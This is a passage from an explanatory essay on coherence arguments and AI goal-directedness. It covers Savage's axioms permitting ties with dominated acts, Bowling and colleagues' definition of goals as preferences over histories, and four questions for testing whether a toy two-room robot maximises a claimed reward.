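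The answer is correct, and the claim that training removes strange preferences has another problem. Training acts on behaviour, so it can't separate two rewards that make the same choices optimal. If we train the robot with a reward for every step that ends in Right, a robot that cares only about Go-Right's indicator reward also earns the maximum reward, unless we also train with the wires crossed.

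Another commenter accepted the body of Shah's post but called its title false, arguing that the worrying argument works if developers train for reward maximisation, as they do. The post's defender replied that coherence arguments usually assume only that an agent does well by its own preferences, whatever they are. If "doing well" means scoring highly on a measure of future outcomes, goal-directedness follows, but partly because it is built into that definition.

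### Maximisers that tie with something worse

The coherence arguments that Shah discusses begin from the claim that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, shows that people who obey the theory can also make dominated choices.

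Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between acts, where an act gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. His axioms require infinitely many states and count every set of states as an event. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the axioms force each single state to have probability 0, although all of them together have probability 1. This is possible because the theory requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events.

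Adding 1/n utility to an act in each state n makes it better in every state. The first thousand states have total probability 0, so they contribute nothing to the improved act's expected advantage. In all the others the gain is below 1/1000, so the expected advantage is also below 1/1000. The same reasoning works with any finite number in place of a thousand, so the advantage is exactly 0. The two acts therefore tie, and a maximiser may choose the one that is worse in every state. *Savage Without Monotonicity* develops the result for outcomes measured on a continuous scale.

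A commenter pointed out that the proof depends on requiring probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. The post's author agreed that the problem disappears under the usual modern rule, which extends this requirement to infinite sequences of events, if we also drop Savage's assumption that every set of states has a probability.

Savage's axioms exclude some preferences, so they aren't vacuous, but they allow a choice that almost everyone would call a mistake. This problem doesn't affect the robot in two rooms, which faces finitely many histories of any given length. It does show again how much depends on ties, because an agent can maximise expected utility without rejecting every inferior option.

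### Goals that come before behaviour

Bowling and colleagues raise a different objection to defining goals by behaviour alone. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If the goal is to follow a certain policy, the computation only has to carry out that policy or restate it in another form. In Kosoy's terms, the goal already contains everything the agent was supposed to work out.

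They therefore define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or over gambles between histories, without reference to any environment. The environment then determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to discover how to reach the ones it prefers. Someone could state the goal "Be in Left" before learning how the rooms are connected. Under this definition, an agent can fail at its goal, and two agents with the same goal can differ in intelligence.

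Indicator rewards still qualify, since "always choose switch" is also a preference over histories. What changes is that the preference must stay fixed when the environment changes. For an ordinary Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add one axiom to the standard axioms of expected utility. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories. In terms of utility it requires

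u(t, then h₂) − u(t, then h₁) = γ(t) × (u(h₂) − u(h₁)),

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step.

This requirement excludes some goals, such as "switch exactly three times". Let the goal's utility be 1 for histories with exactly three switches and 0 for others. Suppose h₁ contains two switches and h₂ contains three, so u(h₂) − u(h₁) = 1. Adding one switch to the start of each makes h₁ a success and h₂ a failure, so the difference becomes −1. The discount factor would have to be −1, which the axiom forbids. No Markov reward on the robot's observations and actions can express this goal, so the claim that a system's goals take that form could be false.

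### Questions to ask about a claimed reward

The replies suggest four questions to ask when someone says that a system maximises a reward R:

1. Did they decide what R may depend on before they saw the behaviour?
2. Is the policy uniquely optimal for R?
3. Is R much shorter than the policy?
4. Does the same R account for the behaviour in several environments?

The answer to the first question can change the verdict on Pacer. If rewards can depend only on the room, Pacer fits only a constant reward. If the observer watches the pacing and then decides that rewards may depend on actions, "1 for each switch" fits perfectly, but the observer could have found a reward for any of the other policies just as easily. Go-Left passes even if rewards can depend only on the room, because a reward for being in Left makes it uniquely optimal.

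The table gives the answers to the other questions for five claims. The last column shows what the robot would have to do for the same reward to still fit after someone crosses its wires.

| Claim | Uniquely optimal | Reward much shorter than policy | Fits with crossed wires if the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacer maximises a constant reward | No | No | Does anything |
| Pacer maximises switches | Yes | No | Still chooses switch, so it stops moving |
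| Pacer maximises changes of room | Yes | No | Still changes rooms at every step |
| Go-Left maximises time in Left | Yes | Not here, but yes in the building with 100 rooms | Still settles in Left |
| Go-Left maximises its indicator reward | Yes | No | Keeps its old choices and settles in Right |

In the intact rooms, the second and third claims describe the same behaviour, and so do the fourth and fifth. The observer can cross the wires to decide between the claims in each pair. If Go-Left changes its choices and still settles in Left, the observer could have predicted this from the reward for being in Left but not from its old policy. If Go-Left repeats its old choices and ends up in Right, that reward is wrong, however short its description.

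Pacer could pass the same kind of test. If it starts to choose stay once the wires are crossed, and so keeps moving between the rooms, then "it maximises changes of room" will have correctly predicted the behaviour of a robot that seemed to be moving aimlessly.
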